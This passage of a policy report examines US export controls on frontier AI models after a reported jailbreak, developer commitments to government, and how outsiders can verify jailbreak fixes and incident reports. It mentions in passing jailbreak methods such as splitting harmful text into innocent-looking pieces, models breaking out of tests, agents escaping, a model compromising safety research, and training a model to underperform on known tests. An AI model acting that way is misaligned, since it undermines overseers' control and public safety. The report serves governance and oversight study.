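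Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could control models in a more orderly way through 0Y521, its temporary category for items that it thinks deserve control but that are not yet on its list. In January 2020 BIS used this category for software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images, and required a licence for every country except Canada. It could publish a similar entry for models above some level of hacking ability. Every developer would then know the threshold, and competitors with equally capable models would face the same requirement. But the entry would still control an item, so BIS would also need the Remote Access Security Act or something like it before it could safely apply the entry to people who only send prompts.

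Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models, but also that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Until BIS publishes rules or guidance, developers have to infer its position from one withdrawn letter.

### Whether export law can require a fix

The two powers that Lutnick cited let BIS require a licence, but neither lets it order a company to repair a classifier. Anthropic could have complied with the June letter indefinitely by keeping both models switched off. If it had been able to identify its users' nationality, it could have served Americans and permanent residents without fixing the bypass.

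Export law can, however, make access depend on a fix. This is roughly what happened in June. In his letter of 26 June, as quoted by Axios, Lutnick gave the safeguards as the reason Anthropic no longer needed a licence to share Mythos 5 with the approved organisations. BIS could do this more explicitly by granting a licence on condition that the developer keeps a particular safeguard working. Breaking a licence condition is a violation, so the developer would have an enforceable duty to maintain the safeguard, but only for as long as it wanted to use the licence.

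For a company with hundreds of millions of users and many foreign employees, a condition on foreign access works much like an order to repair the model, because giving up every foreign customer would be ruinous. But officials relying on such a condition cannot set a repair deadline and fine the company for missing it. They also have to keep showing that the problem concerns foreigners, which is awkward when the flaw is equally available to Americans.

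The theory that some of a model's answers are themselves exports could come closest to creating a real duty to fix known jailbreaks. Suppose a developer learns that a jailbreak makes its model give foreign users controlled technology for new hacking tools. Each such answer could be an export without a licence, and the developer could no longer claim ignorance. It would have to stop sending those answers, most obviously by retraining the classifier, though it could also block foreign users or withdraw the model. The theory is untested, and it would apply only to answers containing controlled information that nobody had yet published.

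Treating model access as an export would not address a jailbreak that an American criminal uses against an American hospital. Nothing in that case goes to a foreign person, so the Bureau of Industry and Security has no export to license.

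## Complying with an export order, and developers' promises to the US government

Whether or not Lutnick's letter of 12 June was lawful, it threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties. To obey it and still keep Fable 5 online, the company would have had to know every user's nationality.

### What an export order requires of a developer

A company that receives an is-informed letter can either stop the exports the letter covers or apply to BIS for a licence. The application describes the item, the recipient and the intended use. BIS shares it with other departments, and the agencies normally have 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President. If the licence is for a foreign employee, the company also supplies the person's work history and immigration status and explains what technology they would see.

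That process suits a manufacturer with a few dozen foreign buyers, but Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users. BIS could have covered many of them with a single licence, but the military-intelligence rule required a presumption of denial, so Anthropic negotiated instead.

A court can fine a company up to $1 million for each wilful violation and send individuals to prison for up to 20 years. BIS can also ban a company from exporting. Civil penalties are the bigger worry for a developer acting in good faith, because the government does not have to prove that the company knew a user was foreign. If a model has 100 million foreign users and a nationality check wrongly admits one in a thousand of them, the developer faces 100,000 possible violations. At $370,000 each, the maximum civil penalty would be $37 billion. BIS is very unlikely to seek that much, but few lawyers would advise a client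 to rely on that.

Exporters must also keep records of their transactions for five years, whereas Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days. If serving a foreign user is an export, a developer would need to keep proof of users' access, and of its checks on them, for much longer than it now keeps their prompts. Those records could include several hundred million passport scans, which would attract thieves.

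Restricting foreign staff is easier, since an employer already knows who is working on a visa. The company can block those employees from the servers that hold the weights and from internal testing tools that run the model. It also has to avoid going too far, because American law restricts citizenship discrimination in hiring. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of demanding unnecessary documents from permanent residents in the name of export compliance.

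### Why Anthropic shut everyone out

An ordinary account gives a developer an email address, perhaps a payment card, and an internet address that suggests where the user is. None of these establishes citizenship. The letter required a licence for a French student in Boston but not for an American on holiday in Paris, so blocking foreign internet addresses would have wrongly allowed the student access and denied it to the tourist.

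Business customers make compliance harder still, because their software sends requests on behalf of people Anthropic never deals with. Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that foreign employees and contractors can use a model indirectly, through an internal tool or an autonomous agent. Some software adopts the newest model automatically, so a company might have been using Fable 5 without deciding to. The firm advised customers to trace every integration that could call either model, reroute those that foreign staff could use, and keep a record of when they cut off access and what they used instead.

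Anthropic could in time have asked users for identity documents, but the order took effect immediately. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, mentions in passing that shutting down access "may also serve a political purpose" (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). A total shutdown did draw more attention to the order than a partial one would have. But Anthropic had a good practical reason for it on the first evening, and the political explanation is more plausible only for the later days, when the company might have been able to verify some large American customers.

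### Regional and ownership limits

Developers already screen customers more crudely. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China or Russia, and they block connections from countries they do not serve. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies anywhere that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in an unsupported country such as China. These limits are terms of service, so a customer who evades them breaks a contract but not necessarily a law.

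These checks are fairly easy to evade. A virtual private network can make a user in Shanghai appear to be in Singapore. Resellers hide the real customer, and three Chinese firms used them to obtain 16 million exchanges with Claude even though Anthropic did not sell to China. The ownership test relies on company records that can be false or out of date, and a business whose Chinese shareholder owns 49% can pass it.

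SK Telecom would almost certainly have passed an ownership test too, since its parent is Korean. Officials objected to the carrier's "ties" to China, which no shareholding threshold measures. A developer that wants to satisfy the government would therefore have to ask officials about individual customers, as Anthropic did when it showed them its list of 111 organisations.

### How the 26 June letter reopened Mythos 5

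Lutnick's second letter made compliance much simpler by exempting approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic now had to establish only that a request came from an organisation on the attached list, Annex A. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

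The exemption was still narrow. The passage Axios quotes mentions employees but not contractors, whom many companies use for security work. Foreign members of Project Glasswing also had to wait, and on 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for international partners.

The letter also recorded that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but it gave no details, so outsiders could not tell what Anthropic was obliged to do. Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirement "should circumstances change", which allowed him to reimpose the controls whenever he thought it necessary.

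### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), had already required agencies to design a more general, voluntary scheme within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026).

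A month earlier, in May, Google, Microsoft and xAI had made a similar commitment to let CAISI evaluate their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

The order also created an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", led by the Treasury, which coordinates the search for flaws in ordinary software, confirms them and helps distribute patches. This is quite different from the clearinghouse for jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed. If a jailbroken model found a flaw in a widely used email server, the Treasury's clearinghouse could help get the server patched, but the order gives it no role in repairing the model's safeguards.

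The order provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. This clause limits only what that section authorises, and a different section preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Companies still took comfort from the clause because it reads as a ban on mandatory approval, and a White House official later cited it as one. The order created no licensing system, but it left BIS free to demand an export licence under the 2018 Act, which BIS did ten days after the order.

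Agencies finished the scheme around the start of August and decided not to publish it. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". On 9 September a coalition ranging from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity asked the President to release the scheme, in a letter published by ARI (2026). The coalition accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts, but argued that sharing the scheme only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

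Keeping the hacking tests secret is defensible, since a developer could train a model to do badly on tests it had seen. Secrecy is much harder to defend for the rules on what a developer must hand over and when, because a start-up that wanted to cooperate could not find out what cooperation involved until officials invited it in.

### Anthropic's four commitments

On 30 June, the day Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, Anthropic published four commitments to the government:

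1. **Early access.** Anthropic will give officials models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
2. **Information sharing.** When "significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns are identified", it will "quickly investigate, triage, and notify appropriate government counterparts". It will share the new safeguards it builds in response, send officials its threat reports before publication and take part in the Treasury's clearinghouse.
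3. **Joint research.** It will set up teams to work on government priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
4. **A common standard.** It will work with the government and competitors on voluntary security and evaluation standards for frontier developers.

The second commitment is the closest any developer has publicly come to accepting a duty to report jailbreaks, but it might not have covered the jailbreak that prompted it. It applies to significant jailbreaks, and Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as minor. Anthropic could have tied the commitment to its draft severity scale, for example by agreeing to report everything from CJS-2 upwards, but that would still have excluded Amazon's finding, which scores CJS-0 on Anthropic's own tests. The commitment also uses the word "quickly" instead of setting a deadline.

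The commitment does not mention unauthorised access either. If outsiders guessed the address of another restricted model, as the Discord group did with Mythos Preview, and used it harmlessly, Anthropic could say there had been no jailbreak and no pattern of misuse.

Lutnick's version of the bargain may go further. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed to report "malicious activity" to the government in exchange for an end to the controls. That phrase could cover an intruder's attempt to steal weights, and it doesn't require the activity to be significant. But it might not cover a researcher's jailbreak, because a researcher is not malicious. The two descriptions may refer to the same promise, and a dispute over a particular incident could depend on which wording the parties agreed to.

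### OpenAI's limited release at government request

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6, whose strongest version is called Sol. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" ability.

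OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got access on 26 June, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It is unclear how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI described the process to them as sending names and receiving feedback. That feedback differs little from approval if OpenAI would have dropped any customer that officials disliked.

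OpenAI objected to making this the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others. OpenAI also described a standing process for reproducing, ranking and fixing newly discovered jailbreaks, then adding them to its regular tests. This process is useful, but unlike Anthropic's second commitment, it includes no promise to tell the government.

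CAISI carried out more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had a green light, and the public launch followed two days later. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official disputed the term "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide about releases.

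The two episodes had quite similar results for users, who waited thirteen days for OpenAI's model and more than eighteen for Fable 5 to return. But OpenAI's delay was much less disruptive because nobody had yet built anything on the model. This is a good argument for the early-access scheme, since it is far better for officials to raise concerns before a release than on a Friday afternoon three days after it.

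### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies' signatories were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns xAI. Amazon, whose researchers found the June bypass, did not sign.

The Accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

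- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it identifies
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

The signatories set dates for these measures on 3 December, at a meeting with the President's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors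 have no deadline for finishing their work.

Mascellino's account of the four layers does not include jailbreaks or outsiders' unauthorised use of models. The Accord does address unauthorised access by models to other people's computers. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is a response to the summer's incidents, in which models broke out of tests.

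The Accord's general wording could still cover a jailbreak. If an auditor found that a universal jailbreak defeated a company's controls on cyber risk, this would naturally count as an identified problem that the company had agreed to fix. But the company would largely decide how soon to fix it, and the Accord creates no regulatory penalty for not fixing it. Trump called the agreement morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

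### How voluntary the promises are

A promise is hardly voluntary if refusing to make it would bring an export order. Kessler came close to saying this in July, when he told Congress that BIS had tools to limit the spread of models if companies did not follow the executive order's process. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was more direct in October. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, he said they were, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026). Michael is also a vice chair of the AI task force, where he is responsible for relations with developers and for how they report incidents.

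Michael cited Anthropic as an example, saying it had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. Lutnick's letter arrived more than four hours after the government's first reported call, so Michael must have been counting from a later refusal or misremembering. Either way, his lesson for other developers is that refusing can quickly lead to export controls, and he is the official to whom they will report incidents.

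Some critics think this already amounts to licensing. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, has argued that the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, according to Roytburg and Nolan. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that it was in effect a "backdoor" one. Their main complaint is that a company cannot look up the criteria or appeal against a decision. Legion, for example, sued over the controls, but the government lifted them before a judge could rule.

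The pressure was greatest for Anthropic's June commitments, which it made to get its best product back. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that investors would have worried about the government's power to switch off its models. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after the order against Anthropic and almost certainly considered that precedent, although it had been briefing officials on GPT-5.6 before then. The Accord looks closest to a free choice, since its requirements are mild and most large developers already met some of them.

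Officials can reply that every government backs some requests with the possibility of using its powers, and that a company that cooperates to avoid an order can at least negotiate the terms. That defence is reasonable when the power clearly exists and has known limits. Here, however, the companies were bargaining under the threat of a power whose application to ordinary users is legally doubtful, and they were unlikely to get a timely ruling on it.

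The threat of export controls is also a poor way to enforce most of the promises. If Meta has not hired an auditor by 31 December, BIS cannot fine it for that. BIS could send a letter requiring a licence for Meta's models, but it would have to give a national security reason, and the lack of an auditor is a weak one. The threat is much more credible when a model is dangerous.

### Bills that would replace private letters

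Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for something more predictable. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that the rules should be codified in "strong regulation" and apply equally to every frontier developer. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. The President's task force had 120 days from mid-October to consider how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of risks, including "model control and accountability", from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members include David Sacks.

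Of the bills in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act would do the most to settle the legal argument over the June letter. But it would mainly strengthen BIS's position, because the department that sent the letter would still decide whether to control a model.

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which two House members from different parties released in June, is broader. According to EY, the draft is more than 250 pages long and would require frontier developers to undergo third-party audits, publish transparency reports and report incidents. It would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, which would probably displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Most of these measures would help officials learn about a problem, but EY's summary doesn't mention a procedure for taking a released model offline. An official who wanted to do that quickly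 might still turn to export law.

Anthropic's own draft does cover that decision. Politico published the confidential text in October, after the company had circulated it in Congress. According to The Next Web, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, which would make it easier for a developer to choose a lenient evaluator, and the draft would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

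Under Anthropic's draft, the government would probably have lost in June, because it would have had to show a judge that the technique at issue threatened an imminent catastrophe. The technique found known flaws, which less capable models could also find in Anthropic's tests. People who think the June order was a mistake will see this as an advantage of the draft. But the government would have to meet the same standard for a universal jailbreak that unlocked Mythos's abilities, and attackers might have had that jailbreak for days before officials could prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

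A better rule might let officials briefly suspend a model on limited evidence, as the EU's AI Act does in urgent cases. The suspension would end automatically unless they persuaded a judge within a few days to extend it. Officials could then have acted just as quickly on 12 June, but they would have had to produce the NSA's "proof" by the following week.

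## What outsiders can verify

Neither the NSA's "proof" about Fable 5 nor Amazon's paper is public. Journalists, researchers and customers checking whether a developer did its duty have to rely mostly on what companies and governments choose to release. From that, they can confirm that a model went offline, but seldom that a developer fixed a jailbreak or reported an incident.

### Whether a developer fixed a jailbreak

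Outsiders cannot check the June repair by repeating the reported attack on the repaired model, because nobody has published Amazon's prompts. A researcher could write similar prompts from Moussouris's description. If those prompts failed, it would be unclear whether the new classifier had blocked Amazon's technique or the researcher had reconstructed it badly.

The next best evidence would be a published test by someone who has the original report and does not work for Anthropic. CAISI has tested both the old and the new safeguards, but the public knows its verdict only through Anthropic. As of early December 2026, NIST, its parent agency, listed CAISI publications with results for several Chinese models but none for Fable 5. Anthropic's one-sentence summary leaves out how many attacks CAISI tried, how many succeeded and whether CAISI's researchers varied Amazon's technique.

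CAISI can publish quickly when it chooses to. It finished assessing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July, and released the main findings nine days later (CAISI, 2026). It found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. A similarly short summary for Fable 5 would tell outsiders a good deal while giving attackers very little help.

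The difference is understandable. CAISI can test GLM-5.2 without permission because anyone can download it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name, explains that the centre tests American companies' models under voluntary agreements. A developer might stop cooperating if it expected the centre to publish every weakness. The centre's official tasks also include working to ensure American dominance of international standards, which gives it little reason to embarrass American companies.

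Most of CAISI's work is not public. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, but NIST's list names only a handful of the models it has tested. Many of the unpublished evaluations would not show outsiders whether a jailbreak had been fixed, because developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed to let it test what the model can do.

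The UK AI Security Institute has published more about American models. The posts listed on its website include tests of Mythos Preview's and GPT-5.5's hacking abilities and a 2024 pre-release assessment of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In late November 2026, the list included no separate test of Fable 5's safeguards.

When UK AISI wrote in 2025 about its work on safeguards with Anthropic and OpenAI, it sent readers to the two companies' websites for the details. Anthropic admits in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that the government testers found universal jailbreaks. One method broke harmful text into pieces that looked innocent. A company has no motive to invent a finding like that, so the admission is credible, but readers can't tell what else the testers found.

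UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, the institute's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried, although finding a universal jailbreak, which once took minutes, now takes longer. These results are good evidence about the industry, but they cannot show whether a particular company fixed a particular jailbreak.

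A system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model, can also contain outside results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, cites a UK AISI finding in the card that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing that finding. But a system card describes a model around the time of its launch, so it doesn't cover later repairs unless the developer updates it.

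Independent researchers can test any public model without waiting for its developer. One team has already built most of what researchers would need to check a repair. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the red-team study that confirmed jailbreaks on 5.0% of harmful requests to Fable 5, also covers Opus 4.8 and Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1. The same five AI judges assessed all three models, and a jailbreak counted only if at least four agreed. If researchers ran the same attacks with the same judges before and after a repair, they could credit most of any improvement to the developer. For the June repair, they had less than four days to collect the "before" results.

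Fable 5 is also awkward to test because some of its answers come from another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. A jailbreak tester who did not record which model had answered could mistake a harmful reply from Opus 4.8 for a failure of Fable 5's classifier. Outsiders could not test the restricted Mythos 5.

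Customers can check for themselves whether Fable 5's classifiers behave roughly as Anthropic describes. Anthropic has published a detailed list of what the classifiers should block, such as writing ransomware or developing exploits, and what they should allow, such as debugging and analysing logs. Users also get a notice when the model blocks a request. However, a security team that tests the classifiers with too many forbidden requests will look like an attacker.

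Bounty figures are harder to interpret. Arms Cyber, a security vendor, writes that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal bypass. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, by the bounty platform 0DIN, reports 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. Both could be right, since a working jailbreak need not be universal. But 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 when Anthropic switched it off, so a shorter test may explain some of the drop from 91 to 11. Neither source's figures show how long developers took to fix jailbreaks.

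A few reviewers see more than the public does. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when the company publishes a heavily redacted risk report on its most capable models. METR wrote in October 2026 that material withheld from the public had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

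### Whether a developer reported an incident

California and New York exempt incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders cannot look up whether a developer has filed one. California's first yearly summary of the reports is due in 2027 and New York's in 2028.

The summaries will be of limited use even when they exist. A reader might learn that developers reported three critical safety incidents in a year, but not which developers reported them or whether they met the deadline. Readers will be able to make one crude check. If a death that clearly met the definition was in the news and the state's summary for that year showed no incidents, either the developer failed to report it or the state interpreted the law differently.

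The EU's AI Act does not require the AI Office to publish the incident reports it receives, or a yearly summary of them. Outsiders are more likely to learn from a formal investigation that a developer failed to report an incident. They may do so if the Commission opens proceedings over the AI agents that escaped in the summer.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The last two are to notify the government and to share information publicly. They apply when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. The guidance counts an action as instructed if an attacker tricked the agent into it, so it doesn't cover most jailbreaks.

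The best public comparison of what developers promise to tell governments is in the summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, which uses evidence collected up to 3 June:

| Developer | What the institute found about notifying governments |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A published procedure for identifying serious incidents and reporting them within legal deadlines |
| OpenAI | No written requirement to notify any outside body |
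| Google DeepMind | An aim to share information if a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety |
| Meta | Summaries of its assessments of internal use, "as appropriate" |
| xAI | Nothing found |
| Mistral | Nothing found |

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for serious incidents at Anthropic. The company has since published a procedure, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and the AI Act. The procedure names an incident commander, who assembles a response team.

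The comparison covers only policies, and a company can fail to follow even an excellent written procedure. OpenAI must also report critical safety incidents in California, whatever its own documents require. Anthropic publishes figures on banned accounts, appeals and requests from law enforcement. These show that it enforces its rules against users, but not whether it told a government about an intruder.

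Securities filings are more reliable than company blogs in one respect, because investors can sue over a materially false statement. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned investors about the FTC's investigation, which suggests that it takes the investigation seriously. But risk warnings mostly describe what might happen, and a company can leave out any incident that would not matter to a reasonable investor. A jailbreak that took its best product offline for eighteen days would matter, but one that it quietly fixed in a week probably would not.

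Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission also send companies questions about their filings. The commission normally publishes these letters and the replies, but no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends. If the staff asked Anthropic about the June order, its reply may eventually be one of the more careful accounts available.

### Whether a developer obeyed an export order

The Export Control Reform Act makes export licence applications, decisions and related information confidential and exempts them from public records requests, unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. If Anthropic had applied for a licence in June, the public would have had no right to see the application or the decision.

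The public usually learns of an is-informed letter from the company that received it. Nvidia disclosed its August 2022 letter in a securities filing within days. Anthropic announced the June order on the evening it arrived, and journalists then obtained parts of the text. A privately held company might have been able to keep such a letter quiet, at least if it could comply without cutting off its customers.

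In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Liccardo, Obernolte and colleagues, 2026), four House members had to rely on "publicly available accounts and discussions with relevant experts" to describe Lutnick's letter. They asked for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the letter, and offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary.

The Act gives congressional committees stronger rights to information than it gives individual members. A committee responsible for export controls can obtain licensing information if its chair or senior minority member asks, but it must normally keep confidential material secret. S&P Global reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior minority member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at the July hearing that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. He is one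 of the few people who could demand the evidence behind this letter, but he might not be allowed to disclose it.

Legion's lawsuit could have produced a public explanation, because a judge would probably have required the government to defend the order, but the case ended before that happened.

Outsiders could easily check compliance in June only because Anthropic shut everyone out, so anyone with an account could see that both models were gone. After 26 June, when approved organisations regained access to Mythos 5, an outsider would have needed the list of those organisations and Anthropic's access logs to know whether the company was following the rules. Only insiders could confirm that it had kept its foreign engineers away from Fable 5. BIS publishes its orders when it penalises a company, but that can be years after the violation.

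### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show | Who controls its release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AISI tests | How safeguards hold up against experts with unusual access | Much about Fable 5's repair, while CAISI's results stay private | The institutes, which depend on developers' cooperation |
| System cards | What the developer and its invited testers found before launch | Whether a later fix worked | The developer |
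| Independent tests | How a public model responds to attacks the testers have | Whether a confidential jailbreak still works | The testers, though the developer can close their accounts |
| Bounty counts | That people found working jailbreaks | How long each one stayed open | The platform or the developer |
| Developers' misuse reports | That the developer caught a particular abuser | What it missed or left out | The developer |
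| State incident summaries | Roughly how many incidents developers reported | Which developer reported, and whether it was on time | California and New York |
| Securities filings | Events and risks that matter to investors | Technical details and smaller incidents | The company, under federal disclosure rules |
| Export letters and licences | What the government demanded, and when | Whether the company complied | The Commerce Department and the company |
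| Lawsuits and hearings | How officials justify a decision | Classified evidence, or anything a court never reaches | Judges and committees |

Most of the evidence about jailbreak fixes comes from developers or depends on their cooperation, so outsiders checking a fix mainly need a tester the developer does not control. To check a misuse report, they need the government to confirm that it arrived, because most of the evidence about reporting and export controls is in government files.

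### The facts that would confirm a timely fix

Four published facts would let an outsider confirm that a developer had fixed a reported jailbreak on time:

1. the date the developer received the report, as recorded by someone outside the company
2. the deadline that applied
3. the date the fix went live for all users
4. the results of a test by someone the developer does not control, showing how often the original technique and new variations of it worked before and after the fix, and how many attempts the tester made

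An outside record of when a jailbreak first became known would stop a developer from counting the time to fix it from a later date. The number of attempts to repeat the jailbreak also matters, because a small test proves little. If 20 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A tester needs about 300 failures in a row to be equally confident that the rate is below 1%. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent.

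A researcher could prove later which jailbreak prompts they reported, without making them public, by publishing a cryptographic hash of them on the day of the report. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different string. Nobody could practically recover a long set of prompts from the hash, but a regulator who received the prompts could hash them to check that the tester had used the ones reported.

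For Amazon's jailbreak, only the date of the fix, 1 July, is firmly public. No one has published the exact date Amazon told Anthropic about it. No law set a deadline, and the only reported one, of 90 minutes, comes from unnamed sources. Anthropic gives a figure of over 99% but not the number of attempts behind it.

A central office could collect all four facts. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, has proposed that the US government collect reports of new jailbreaks centrally and assess their severity. Such an office could record when each report arrived, set the deadline and arrange the test. Outsiders would benefit only if it also published the results, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would. CAISI's silence about Fable 5 suggests that a government office would not publish them unless the law required it.
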